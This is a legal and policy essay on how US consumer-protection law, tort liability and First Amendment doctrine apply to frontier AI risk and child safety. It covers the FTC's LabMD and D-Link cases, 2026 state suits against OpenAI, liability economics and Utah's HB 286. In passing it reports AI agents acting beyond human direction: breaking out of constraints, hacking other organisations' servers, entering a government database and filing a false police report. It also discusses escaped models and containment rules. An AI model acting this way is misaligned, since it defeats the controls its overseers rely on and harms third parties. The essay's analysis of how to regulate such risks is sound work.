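The FTC's case against LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Atlanta, tested what "likely" means. An employee had installed file-sharing software on a work computer, which exposed a file containing the names, birth dates and Social Security numbers of about 9,300 patients to anyone on the same file-sharing network. A security company found the file in 2008 and later gave it to the FTC. The FTC had no evidence that anyone had used the file for identity theft.

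An administrative judge at the FTC dismissed the case in 2015, because he took "likely" to mean probable and the FTC's lawyers had shown only that harm was possible. The commissioners reversed him in July 2016. They held that exposing medical information was an injury in itself, and that a practice can be unfair if the potential injury is large, even if it is unlikely.

That second holding matters for frontier AI. Suppose poor security creates a 2 percent chance of a theft that leads to a $10 billion attack. The commissioners could treat the expected loss of $200 million as a likely substantial injury, but the administrative judge could not, because a 2 percent chance is far from probable.

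LabMD appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In November 2016 the court suspended the FTC's order while it considered the appeal. It expressed preliminary doubt about the commissioners' reading of "likely", writing that it did not read the word to include something with a low likelihood. In June 2018 the court vacated the order on a different ground. The order told LabMD to set up a "reasonably designed" security program without specifying what the company had to do or stop doing. A court can punish a company for disobeying such an order, so the company has to be able to tell what the order requires.

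In its 2018 decision, the court assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's conduct was unfair, and found the order unenforceable anyway. It did not settle whether a small chance of a very large injury is "likely." It said that a finding of unfairness requires both a consumer injury and a basis in an established legal standard, such as the law of negligence.

A trial court in California was stricter about proof in a case even closer to that of model weights nobody has stolen. The FTC sued D-Link in 2017 over routers and internet cameras that it said hackers could easily take over. That September the judge dismissed the unfairness claim, with permission to refile, because the FTC had not identified any consumer whose device or data had been misused. The deception claims about D-Link's security promises partly survived, and the company settled in 2019. The ruling doesn't bind other courts,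 but it shows that the phrase "is likely to cause" may be of little help to a regulator that can't identify a victim.

I think the commissioners had the better policy, because a regulator that ignores small chances of enormous losses will make bad decisions. But their reading of "likely" was weaker, since people don't normally use the word for a 2 percent chance. The FTC would do better to argue from a smaller and more probable injury. A developer that repeatedly tests models' hacking abilities in poorly secured sandboxes is likely to cause at least one break-in, even if a catastrophe remains very improbable.

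### Compensation and prevention

Negligence and product liability are less flexible, because a person must have been hurt to recover damages. The Raines can bring those claims because their son died. Someone who used a chatbot with the same defect but wasn't injured generally can't collect money for what it might have done. There are limited exceptions. California, for example, lets some people exposed to toxic chemicals recover the cost of medical checkups before they fall ill, but even that requires actual exposure.

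An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, is meant to prevent harm, but the plaintiff still has to show a real threat. In *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction in federal court has to show that irreparable harm is likely without one, not just possible.

*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) shows how damages and injunctions differ. TransUnion, a credit reporting company, had wrongly flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals. Of the 8,185 people in the class, 1,853 had misleading reports sent to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in their files, but nobody outside the company had seen it during the period at issue. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that the second group could not recover damages in federal court for the errors in their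 files, because a risk that never materialized was not a concrete injury unless knowing about it had caused some separate harm. The Court also said that a person facing future harm may seek an injunction if the risk is "sufficiently imminent and substantial."

So even private plaintiffs in federal court don't always have to wait for an injury. But it is hard to show that a catastrophe is "imminent" when it might happen in five years or never. *TransUnion* is also about who may sue in federal court, and most of the AI cases are in state courts, where an attorney general can sue on the public's behalf without having been injured.

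Private groups have a harder time suing before an injury. In November 2026 four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the child-safety group Heat Initiative, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies on incidents in which AI agents acted without human direction, such as gaining access to an Australian government healthcare database and sending a false report to the Philadelphia police. It also quotes the companies' leaders on catastrophe, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

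The plaintiffs want an injunction, but California's Unfair Competition Law lets private parties sue only if they have lost money or property. The state's supreme court eased this rule in 2023 by allowing a doctors' association to sue because it had diverted staff time to fight an insurer's policy. An advocacy group could make a similar argument about AI. Even if that argument succeeds, Amodei's 25 percent estimate is a personal judgment of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor distrust. It is good evidence that the company knew of a danger but much weaker evidence of its size.

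### What the states have pleaded

On June 1, 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) describes injuries people have already suffered: suicides, shootings that ChatGPT allegedly helped plan, teenagers' addiction to the chatbot and a loss of critical thinking skills. It also accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* reports that prosecutors in a separate criminal investigation reviewed ChatGPT's conversations with the accused gunman in a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed two people.

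The complaint has ten counts. Four, under Florida's consumer law, cover unfair, unconscionable and deceptive practices and children's data. Five seek damages for negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn and fraudulent misrepresentation. The last, for public nuisance, asks the court to award money and to stop future harm.

Florida repeatedly accuses OpenAI of inadequate testing. It alleges that the company moved the launch of GPT-4o to the day before a Google release and evaluated the model for one week when it needed months. It calls it an unfair practice to offer a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" and a deceptive practice to claim that ChatGPT had been tested adequately. The state mentions catastrophe only briefly, in the count on defective design, where it argues that OpenAI's leaders knew their technology might cause human extinction and released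 ChatGPT anyway. In the next paragraph, it turns to dangers it calls more immediate, namely self-harm, violence and addiction.

Florida asks the court to forbid the practices it has listed, but it doesn't ask for a specific test. A judge could read that as a request to bar OpenAI from offering ChatGPT without adequate testing. Such an order would have the same problem as the one in LabMD, because nobody could tell from it which tests were adequate. It also probably wouldn't cover a model that only OpenAI's own engineers use. The Florida statute covers "trade or commerce," which it defines as advertising, providing, offering or distributing something, and OpenAI does none of those things with such a model.

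Florida's suit began with injured users, but after the summer's incidents it came to rely partly on loss of control over AI systems. In September, the attorney general asked the court to restrict ChatGPT in the state immediately, citing AI systems that had broken out of their constraints and hacked into other organizations' servers (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

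The eight states that sued on October 14 combined the two subjects from the start. Their main charge, according to Bernard and Hendrix, is that OpenAI called its products safe when they were harmful. The alleged injuries range from suicide and violence to bad tax advice. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that Iowa's petition cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son a fatal combination of drugs was safe. The states also complain of "cyberhacking agents," and Idaho writes of "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse," according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and that it had found nothing close to the July attack when it reviewed its misaligned models.

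KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska is suing under three statutes, including one on the design of online services for children. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a similar suit by Texas. In *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, the privacy organization EPIC sees such cases as proof that "No law has an AI exemption."

The states suing OpenAI can follow a recent successful case against Meta. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a report from the newsletter Platformer, describes how a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for telling the public that its platforms were safe for children. A judge later added $567 million. A deception claim is attractive because the state can compare what the company said with what it knew, without having to predict anything.

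Under consumer-protection law, if a frontier AI developer falsely says it tests every model for help with biological weapons, a state can sue before anyone has made a weapon. But the usual remedy is to make the developer stop making the false claim, which it can do by testing more or by promising less. SB 53 addresses this by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework.

Two parts of the October suits go further. Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's internal testing of autonomous agents. According to Reuters, as quoted by Platformer, the states also want courts to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can ensure that they are aligned with human values. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports this request in only some of the legal demands.

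The request on self-improving models is the only reported remedy in these suits that would clearly apply before release, and it is stricter than anything in SB 53. It would in effect require OpenAI to test whether a model is aligned with human values, but no accepted test for that exists. A court would also have to match the order to the violation it found. If the states prove that ChatGPT gave teenagers dangerous advice and that OpenAI lied about it, a judge could order changes to ChatGPT and its advertising. A ban on self-improving models would need proof of a different violation, and the rogue agents are a much better basis for that than the advice to teenagers.

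California's suit, filed in November, avoids this mismatch because it is about the July attack itself. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* uses the Unfair Competition Law, which covers any unfair "business act or practice" and so applies whether or not a product was offered to consumers.

### When a safety rule regulates speech

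Platformer expects OpenAI to argue that ChatGPT's answers are speech protected by the First Amendment. A statute that required testing could face the same objection. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to laws that restrict speech because of its content, and few laws survive it. The government has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work.

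Courts sometimes apply a less demanding standard to speech restrictions that protect children. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6–3 to uphold a Texas law that requires websites to check visitors' ages if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Children have no constitutional right to see that material, so the majority treated the burden on adults as incidental. It applied intermediate scrutiny, which requires a law to advance an important interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

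*Paxton* helps states that want age checks for sexually explicit chatbots. It helps them much less with a chatbot that flatters a lonely teenager, because minors have a right to most speech that isn't sexually explicit. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, partly because the state could not show that the games caused children harm.

The Ninth Circuit's decision in *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) deals more directly with assessment before release. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act required a business to write a report before it offered a new online service that children were likely to use. The report had to identify risks to children, including exposure to harmful content, and the business had to plan how to reduce those risks. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, challenged the law.

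The court blocked the reporting requirement, holding that the state was forcing companies to give opinions about harmful content and recruiting them as censors. It reached this conclusion even though the reports would go to the attorney general only on request and stay confidential. California could have chosen less restrictive measures, such as educating parents or encouraging voluntary content filters. The court distinguished these reports from rules that make a business disclose plain facts, such as how many privacy requests it has received.

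The Ninth Circuit sent the rest of the act back to the trial judge, who blocked all of it in March 2025, and California appealed. Other Ninth Circuit rulings have been mixed. In September 2024 the court ruled against a California law that made social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. A year later it left most of the state's limits on personalized feeds for minors in force. In November 2025 it temporarily blocked a law requiring companies to report their climate-related financial risks, but not one requiring them to report their greenhouse gas emissions. The court gave no reasons for the November order, though it fits the distinction between measurements and opinions about risk.

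Adam's Law may be vulnerable to the same challenge as the Design Code. Like the Code, it requires an assessment of risks to children before a company offers a product, and many of those risks come from what a chatbot says. The state could answer that operators mostly have to summarize tests they have run, which is closer to reporting facts. It could also question whether a chatbot's output is protected speech at all. Judge Conway was unwilling to assume that it is in the Garcia case, but an early ruling by one trial judge doesn't settle the question.

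How judges view the technology could affect the answer. Abiri (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Media*, argues that generative AI is the next step after search engines and social media, and that governments should regulate it as media instead of concentrating on measurable risks. Although Abiri wants more regulation, a court that accepts the comparison with media has a reason to apply the free-speech cases about media, in which rules like the Design Code have failed.

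### Physical danger and content

A capability-testing duty is probably legally safer if its purpose is to prevent physical danger. The difference is clearest for hacking. When testers check whether a model can break into a network, they measure what the model does to a computer, and the result would be the same whatever opinions it expressed. A state that requires this test has no obvious interest in suppressing an idea.

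Biological weapons are a harder case, because a model helps mainly by giving information, and information is content. The best precedent for the government is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Human rights advocates wanted to teach peaceful dispute resolution to groups that the United States had designated as terrorist organizations. The Supreme Court accepted that the law restricted the advocates' speech because of its content, but upheld the restriction. It did not require the government to prove that the training would lead to an attack, because the law's purpose was to prevent harm before it occurred.

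That is about as close as First Amendment law comes to accepting a rule based on hazard evidence. However, the Court was deferring to Congress and the president on foreign affairs and national security, and a state legislature regulating AI developers couldn't count on the same deference. The law also covered only speech coordinated with designated terrorist groups, while a rule against explaining dangerous biology to anyone would restrict far more speech.

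To solve the problem, a legislature has to make the required tests themselves about physical danger, not just mention it in the bill's findings. The Supreme Court held in *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) that a law that singles out speech by its content gets strict scrutiny even if the government's motive was innocent. If a bill required tests for "harmful or offensive responses," a preamble about cyberattacks would not exempt it from that scrutiny.

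Even under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harms it wants to prevent are "real, not merely conjectural," as the Court said in *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), a case about cable television. The Court allows legislatures to make reasonable predictions, so the harm need not have happened yet. The AI Security Institute's results on hacking would be strong evidence, but a chief executive's estimate of the chance of extinction would not.

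Rules on weight security, sandboxes and shutdown mechanisms raise the fewest First Amendment problems. Requiring a developer to restrict access to its servers, for example, doesn't compel it to make a statement or limit what it can publish, although a ban on releasing weights would be different. Child protection provides the least support for these precautions, but they also need that support least in court.

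Publication duties carry the most legal risk. Parts of SB 53 require developers to describe their own views of catastrophic risk, which resemble the opinions that California could not demand in *NetChoice*. A state could reduce this legal risk by requiring developers to report their tests, the test conditions and the results, and having its own officials judge how dangerous the results are.

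## Whether lawsuits after the fact can control very large harms

Most injury lawsuits are for money, so a company that could be sued has a reason to prevent harm before it happens, and no official has to tell it how. Legislatures could let AI developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for the results if this worked for every kind of harm. It works fairly well for many of the injuries in the chatbot cases. One of the better arguments for frontier rules is that it works badly when the harm is so large that the company could never pay for it.

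### Shavell's four considerations

The Harvard economist Steven Shavell set out the standard version of the argument in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). He finds that four factors determine when the threat of lawsuits controls risk better than rules set in advance.

The choice between liability and regulation depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which is an advantage if the company understands its business better than a regulator does. It also matters whether the company could pay for all the harm. A company with $1 million can't lose more than that, so the threat of a larger judgment gives it no further reason to be careful. The company might also escape suit, perhaps because victims can't tell who hurt them or because the harm appears years later. Finally, both systems cost money to run. Courts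 have to act only when someone has been hurt, while inspectors also spend time on companies that never hurt anybody.

Knowledge and administrative costs usually favor liability, while the risk that those who cause harm can't pay for it or will escape suit favors rules. Shavell thought American law broadly followed this pattern, leaving ordinary accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating activities with "significant hazards to health or to the environment."

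### A harm too large to pay for

The point about inability to pay has a simple mathematical form. Suppose a company spends *x* on care, and *p(x)* is the chance of an accident, which falls as *x* rises. If the accident would cause harm *h*, the total expected cost to society is:

*x* + *p(x)h*

The best amount of care is the *x* that makes this sum smallest. Beyond that point, another dollar of care prevents less than a dollar of expected harm. A company that must pay for all the harm faces the same sum, so it chooses the same *x*. But if its assets *y* are smaller than *h*, the most it can lose is *y*, and it minimizes a different sum:

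*x* + *p(x)y*

Economists call a company "judgment-proof" if it could cause more harm than it can pay for. Such a company spends too little on preventing harm, because each dollar it spends saves the company less than it saves society.

In a hypothetical case, a $2 billion precaution cuts the chance of a $1 trillion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. Expected harm falls from $10 billion to $5 billion, so the benefit to society exceeds the cost. But a developer with $50 billion in assets can lose no more than that amount, so its expected liability falls only from $500 million to $250 million. It declines the precaution because the $250 million saving is far less than the $2 billion cost.

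Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the same developer could cause a wrongful death for which a court would award $10 million. A $20,000 precaution cuts the chance of the death from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The proportions are the same as before, but this time the developer can pay the full award. The precaution saves the developer $50,000 in expected damages, so the developer buys it.

The usual economic argument for making companies pay for wrongful deaths is that they will then treat harm to others as their own cost. Damages can't achieve this in the trillion-dollar example. Anyone who accepts this reasoning for consumer liability therefore has a reason to support rules that apply before the largest harms occur. The argument draws on consumer law but doesn't require that a frontier model has already hurt a child or consumer.

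The argument that lawsuits fail when damage exceeds what a developer can pay covers fewer harms than SB 53 does, because a developer with $50 billion could pay for damage at that law's $1 billion threshold. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses a judgment of about $20 billion as its practical test, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of it. The case for rules in advance is strongest for harms well above that figure, although nobody can know beforehand how large an accident will be.

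Some companies are also rich enough to have the right incentive even in the trillion-dollar example, where the precaution would pay for itself if the developer had at least $400 billion to lose. Google's parent company has a market value above that, but the incentive depends on how much victims could collect. Much of a share price reflects profits that investors expect in the future, and these could vanish after a catastrophe.

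The argument also takes the 1 percent as given. At 0.01 percent, the precaution wouldn't be worth $2 billion to society either. Courts have an advantage here because they can wait to see the harm, while a legislature has to estimate it. Shavell's reasoning helps a legislature choose a tool for an enormous risk, but the legislature still needs evidence that the risk is real.

### Rewarding care

These calculations assume strict liability, under which a company pays even if it was careful. Under negligence, it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, so it can avoid liability by taking good precautions. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that negligence therefore gives developers a better incentive to take care when the harm could bankrupt them.

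Ramakrishnan, who teaches law at Yale, imagines a developer that has $5 billion in assets and might cause $200 billion in damage. Without precautions, the risk of that damage is 2 percent. A basic safety program cuts the risk to 1 percent for $10 million, an advanced one to 0.5 percent for $50 million, and a comprehensive one to 0.1 percent for $200 million. The table shows the cost of each program plus the expected loss, assuming courts can always tell whether the developer met the standard.

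| Expected cost, in millions of dollars | Basic | Advanced | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| To society | 2,010 | 1,050 | 400 |
| To the developer under strict liability | 60 | 75 | 205 |
| To the developer under negligence, if courts require the advanced program | 60 | 50 | 200 |
| To the developer under negligence, if courts require the comprehensive program | 60 | 75 | 200 |

Under strict liability, the developer chooses the basic program, though the comprehensive one is far better for society. Under a negligence rule, the developer upgrades if courts require the advanced program. If they require the comprehensive program, the developer chooses the basic one again, because risking bankruptcy is cheaper than spending $200 million. A negligence rule can therefore improve on strict liability, but on these numbers it can't secure the best result. It would also fail in the trillion-dollar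 example, where the developer wouldn't spend $2 billion on the precaution to save $500 million by escaping liability altogether.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill, would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes. According to its findings, such harm can be too large for any individual victim or downstream company to "absorb or insure." That is a good reason not to leave the loss with them, but a problem for the bill is that the developer may be unable to absorb it either.

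Liability can even make a company more reckless. Ramakrishnan points out that if a developer has already caused a harm that will probably bankrupt it, it has little left to lose while it waits for the judgment. It may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive. In frontier AI, that could mean racing faster toward a more powerful model.

### What developers know

Shavell's point about knowledge favors liability over rules. Developers employ most of the leading experts and can examine their own models, while a regulator may not know which precautions work. A detailed rule could force companies to spend heavily on the wrong precautions.

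But liability also affects what developers choose to learn. Casper and colleagues noted that legal fears can keep companies from writing dangers down, and Ramakrishnan argues that such fears can also discourage testing. A court may order a company that knew of a danger to pay punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish and deter). The company can use careful testing in its defense, but it might still prefer not to look for dangers. Makers of many other dangerous products face the same temptation, but their regulators push them to test. Ramakrishnan considers the problem worse for AI because society depends so heavily on developers to discover the risks.

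Ramakrishnan would therefore require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, with independent experts checking the work. In a 2024 newspaper article, he said detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged, but he now thinks they are emerging. He also considers ways to make liability more effective, such as extra damages for a developer that caused harm without having hired outside evaluators, but doubts they would be enough.

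A regulator's ignorance therefore counts against rules that dictate a method, but much less against the process rules that Casper and colleagues favor.

Legislatures can use both lawsuits and rules. Shavell's companion paper, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), shows that this is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack information and injurers sometimes escape suit or can't pay. *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, by Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), adds that when companies are uncertain about negligence liability, relying on it alone leads to the wrong amount of care, which a safety standard can correct. Ewerhart and Schmitz completed the argument in a 1998 comment with the same title.

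Kolstad and colleagues also conclude that a standard used alongside liability should be lower than one used alone. The standard sets a minimum, and the fear of lawsuits pushes companies to exceed it. A lower standard suits harms that a developer can pay for. When the harm far exceeds the developer's assets, liability adds little deterrence, so prevention depends more on the standard.

### Weil's punitive damages

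In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters for which nobody could pay compensation. He proposes to "pull forward" the missing liability by adding punitive damages to smaller, related cases, so that a defendant who injured one person would also pay for having risked a catastrophe.

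Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* describes an AI system that runs a drug trial and can't recruit enough patients honestly, so it deceives or coerces some into joining. Several fall ill and sue, and ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the system has also shown a flaw that might have led to something much worse. If training and deploying it had created a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction, the developer would owe punitive damages equal to one-millionth of the value of preventing extinction, divided among the related cases.

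The formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, *S*, is:

*S* = *N* × (*CP* / *CT*) × (*EP* / *EA*)

*N* is the expected harm for which no court could collect compensation. *CP* is the plaintiff's own loss, and *CT* is the total expected harm for which courts could collect. *EP* measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is tied to the larger danger. It is 1 if precautions that halve the injury also halve the danger, and 0.2 if they reduce the danger by only 10 percent. *EA* is the average of this measure across all the injuries. The developer therefore gets little credit for precautions that prevent small accidents without making a catastrophe less likely.

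The proposal can work in the trillion-dollar example, where *N* is 1 percent of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance of a smaller accident that reveals the flaw. The developer must owe $20 billion if that accident happens for its expected payment to equal $10 billion. The $2 billion precaution halves *N*, which reduces the amount owed after the accident to $10 billion. The developer now buys the precaution because it saves an expected $5 billion, more than it costs.

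But suppose the chance of the smaller accident is only 5 percent. The bill would have to be $200 billion, or $100 billion with the precaution. A developer with $50 billion can't pay either amount, so the precaution would not reduce what it pays, and the original problem returns. Weil (2024) concedes in *The limits of liability* that the proposal fails for disasters that are unlikely to come with any warning. As this example shows, it can also fail when a warning is possible but improbable.

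Constitutional limits on punitive damages are another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If the smaller accident caused $100 million in harm, a $20 billion award would be 200 times that amount. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises this problem and also doubts that developers could tell clearly from such damages which risks to reduce. It proposes that the government insure against the largest losses and charge developers according to their risk, though it acknowledges that even a government couldn't pay for human extinction.

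Developers might also learn to prevent the revealing accidents without fixing the underlying danger. Weil recognizes this in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, and to prevent it he relies on a measure of how closely the accidents and the danger are connected. A jury would have to estimate that connection. In a case like the Raines', it would have to decide how much the precautions that might have saved Adam would also have reduced the chance of a model escaping human control, and nobody has a reliable number for that.

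More recently, Weil (2026) argued for compulsory liability insurance in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. An insurer that must pay for accidents has a reason to inspect the developer and charge more for dangerous practices. But an insurer can go bankrupt too, so an extreme and very unlikely catastrophe would barely affect the premium it charges. For those risks, Weil would keep targeted public oversight and consider making all frontier developers share the cost of a disaster that any one of them caused. American nuclear operators already share costs this way.

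### Ball's objections

Dean Ball's doubts about liability are mainly about lawsuits against a developer for what its customers do. In his framework for private governance, he compares AI to the telephone and to electricity. If a criminal uses the phone to defraud people, the victims can't sue the phone company. But if an electricity company's badly maintained lines start a fire, the people harmed can sue, because the company itself is at fault.

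Courts often ask whether a company could have foreseen the harm, but Ball thinks this question gives little guidance when the product is intelligence, which people can use for almost anything. He also expects victims to sue whoever has the most money. If a small company carelessly builds an AI agent on a large developer's model, the developer is the obvious target even if the small company is more to blame. Developers who publish their models' weights would be especially exposed to lawsuits, since a plaintiff could always argue that keeping the weights private would have been safer. Judges and juries without expertise would set the industry's first standards, in whichever cases happened to reach trial.

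Shavell's point about running costs applies here. Ball reports that victims receive only about half of the money awarded in American injury lawsuits, and that most of the rest goes to lawyers and administration. He compares this with a federal program for vaccine injuries, in which about 85 percent of the money reaches victims.

The comparison with telephones is imperfect because a phone company only carries a criminal's words, while an AI model can write the fraudulent message or carry out the attack, and its developer can train it to refuse. The comparison also doesn't weaken the case for rules in advance. Ball himself points out that many of the industries with this protection are among the most heavily regulated in the country.

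Ball would shield certified developers from liability unless they acted recklessly. Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own certifiers, giving the certifiers a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. As a safeguard, Ball would let the government revoke a lax certifier's license, which would remove the shield from all its clients. Weil replies that the government would need expert staff to spot the laxity, and Ball's plan is attractive partly because governments struggle to hire such people.

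Limiting a developer's liability for a trillion-dollar harm weakens deterrence only a little, because the developer couldn't have paid anyway. Limiting it for a $1 billion harm weakens deterrence much more. OpenAI has supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would limit developers' liability for harms of $1 billion or more, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The limit would apply if developers had published safety reports and had not acted intentionally or recklessly. Unless the safety reports led to real precautions, such a bill would remove a working incentive and do little to replace it.

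Ball agrees with Weil and Ramakrishnan about the largest risks. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he writes that liability alone "only weakly incentivizes" companies to prevent them, because managers tend to disregard such extreme costs. He suggests narrow technical standards or a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

### Testing, weight security and control

The economics of liability strongly supports mandatory capability testing. Lawsuits can discourage developers from testing, and the main alternatives to regulation depend on test results. Under Weil's proposal, juries would need them to estimate *N* and insurers would need them to set premiums, while certifiers under Ball's proposal would use them to decide who deserves a liability shield. Because regulators know less than developers, a rule should name the dangers to test for and require disclosure, but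 leave room for better testing methods.

The same reasoning supports a minimum standard for weight security, though child-protection arguments give almost no support for one. Someone who steals a model might use it years later, and the victims might never learn which model the attacker used or where it came from. The developer might therefore never be sued, and might be unable to pay if it were. Regulators' knowledge is also less of a disadvantage here, since intelligence agencies may know more than a developer about foreign hackers. Ball's objection to liability for customers' misuse has little force against such a standard, because the standard concerns how the developer protects its own property.

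Lawsuits can do more when a developer loses control of a model. Ball accepts that a developer should face liability if a model escapes during testing and defrauds people, and his proposed liability shield wouldn't cover that case. Ramakrishnan adds that negligence law applies to a model used only inside the company, whereas product liability does not. If an escaped model breaks into one business, the developer can usually pay for the damage, so it has a financial reason to build a better sandbox.

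Weil argues that the precautions that prevent small escapes, including stronger containment and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that would prevent a catastrophe. If so, liability for small escapes also reduces the risk of large ones. But a developer will pay for containment only while it saves more in damages or premiums than it costs. Suppose spending another $100 million would prevent only $10 million in expected losses from small escapes but would also cut the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by 0.1 percentage points. Society would avoid about $1 billion in expected losses. A developer with $50 billion could lose no more than that in a disaster, so it would save only about $60 million and refuse to spend the money. A containment rule could require the spending, provided the regulator had good evidence that it would work.

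## What happened when lawmakers joined child safety to catastrophic risk

Child safety draws bereaved parents to hearings in a way that an economic argument for a containment rule does not. In early 2026, lawmakers in several states combined child safety and catastrophic risk in single bills. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* reported such bills in at least four states, Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. Each bill paired duties modeled on California's SB 53 with duties to protect minors from chatbots. All four failed in that spring's sessions, though in different ways, and Illinois and Nebraska each enacted a law on one of the two subjects alone.

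### Two plans in one Utah bill

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, introduced Utah's HB 286 in January 2026. The version that went furthest, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), covered nearly the same companies as SB 53. It would have required each company to write, publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. Companies running a chatbot that had at least a million monthly users and that minors were likely to use would also have needed a child protection plan.

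| | Public safety plan | Child protection plan |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses models against them | Assesses the potential for harm to minors who talk to the chatbot |
| Mitigation based on the results | Yes | Yes |
| Outside assessors | Yes | Yes |
| Published summary | Before deploying a new frontier model | Before putting a new model into the chatbot |
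| Incident reports within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Risk review before extensive internal use | Yes | No |
| Security of unreleased weights | Yes | No |
| Risks from internal use, including evasion of oversight | Yes, with a report to the state every three months | No |

The bill listed ten things that a public safety plan had to describe. Its requirements for the child protection plan repeated seven of them, often word for word, including the use of industry standards, regular updates and internal governance. Only the public safety plan had to describe how a company reviewed risks before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, how it secured model weights, and how it managed internal use.

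Those three fell outside the child protection plan because of how the bill defined a child safety risk. The risk had to come from a chatbot "operated by the frontier developer" behaving toward a minor in a way that, in a human, would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress. A thief's copy of a model is not a chatbot that the developer operates, and a model that only engineers use never talks to a minor. But catastrophic risk could arise from a model's "development, storage, use, or deployment," which covers a theft from the developer's servers.

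HB 286's drafters wanted to address child safety and catastrophic risk together, so they had a reason to make the child-safety provisions as broad as they could defend. They still left weight security and internal use out of those provisions. This supports the earlier conclusion that children's injuries do little to justify those precautions, although it is only evidence of what the drafters thought. A bolder drafter could have asked companies to consider whether someone might steal a model and use it to produce abuse images.

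The duties that carry over between the two plans are mostly procedural. A company could use the same governance system, publication process and outside firm for both. It would need different tests, because the public safety plan covered what a model was capable of doing and the child protection plan covered how a chatbot would behave in conversation.

The child-safety half was broader in one respect, because it applied to any general-purpose model that a covered company put into its chatbot, even one below the computing threshold. But the bill's $500 million revenue threshold excluded some obvious companies. A Deseret News op-ed cited the deaths of Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine as reasons to pass HB 286. The bill would have covered OpenAI, whose chatbot Adam used, but almost certainly not Character Technologies, the start-up that made the app Sewell used, because its revenue was far below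 $500 million.

### From a unanimous committee to no vote

Fiefia presented the bill to a House committee on January 27 and began with Adam Raine's death. He told the committee that OpenAI had rushed to release the model Adam used because it wanted to keep up with a competitor, and that "a teenager paid the price" (Cabrera, 2026, *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*).

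The Raines allege in their lawsuit that OpenAI rushed its safety testing, but this has not been established. If true, it connects the two halves of the bill better than anything else Fiefia said, because a company that cuts its safety testing short to beat a rival may miss both a chatbot's effect on teenagers and a model's skill at hacking. HB 286 was a weak remedy, however, because it set no minimum length or standard for testing. A company could have tested for a week, published a summary of those tests, and released its model on schedule. Fiefia had already removed a mandatory outside audit and a provision for safety protocol standards.

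He also assured the committee that the bill "doesn't touch development." The bill would not have required companies to get permission to build or release a model, but a company's public safety plan would have had to cover models in internal use and the security of unreleased weights. The company would therefore have had duties long before it had a product.

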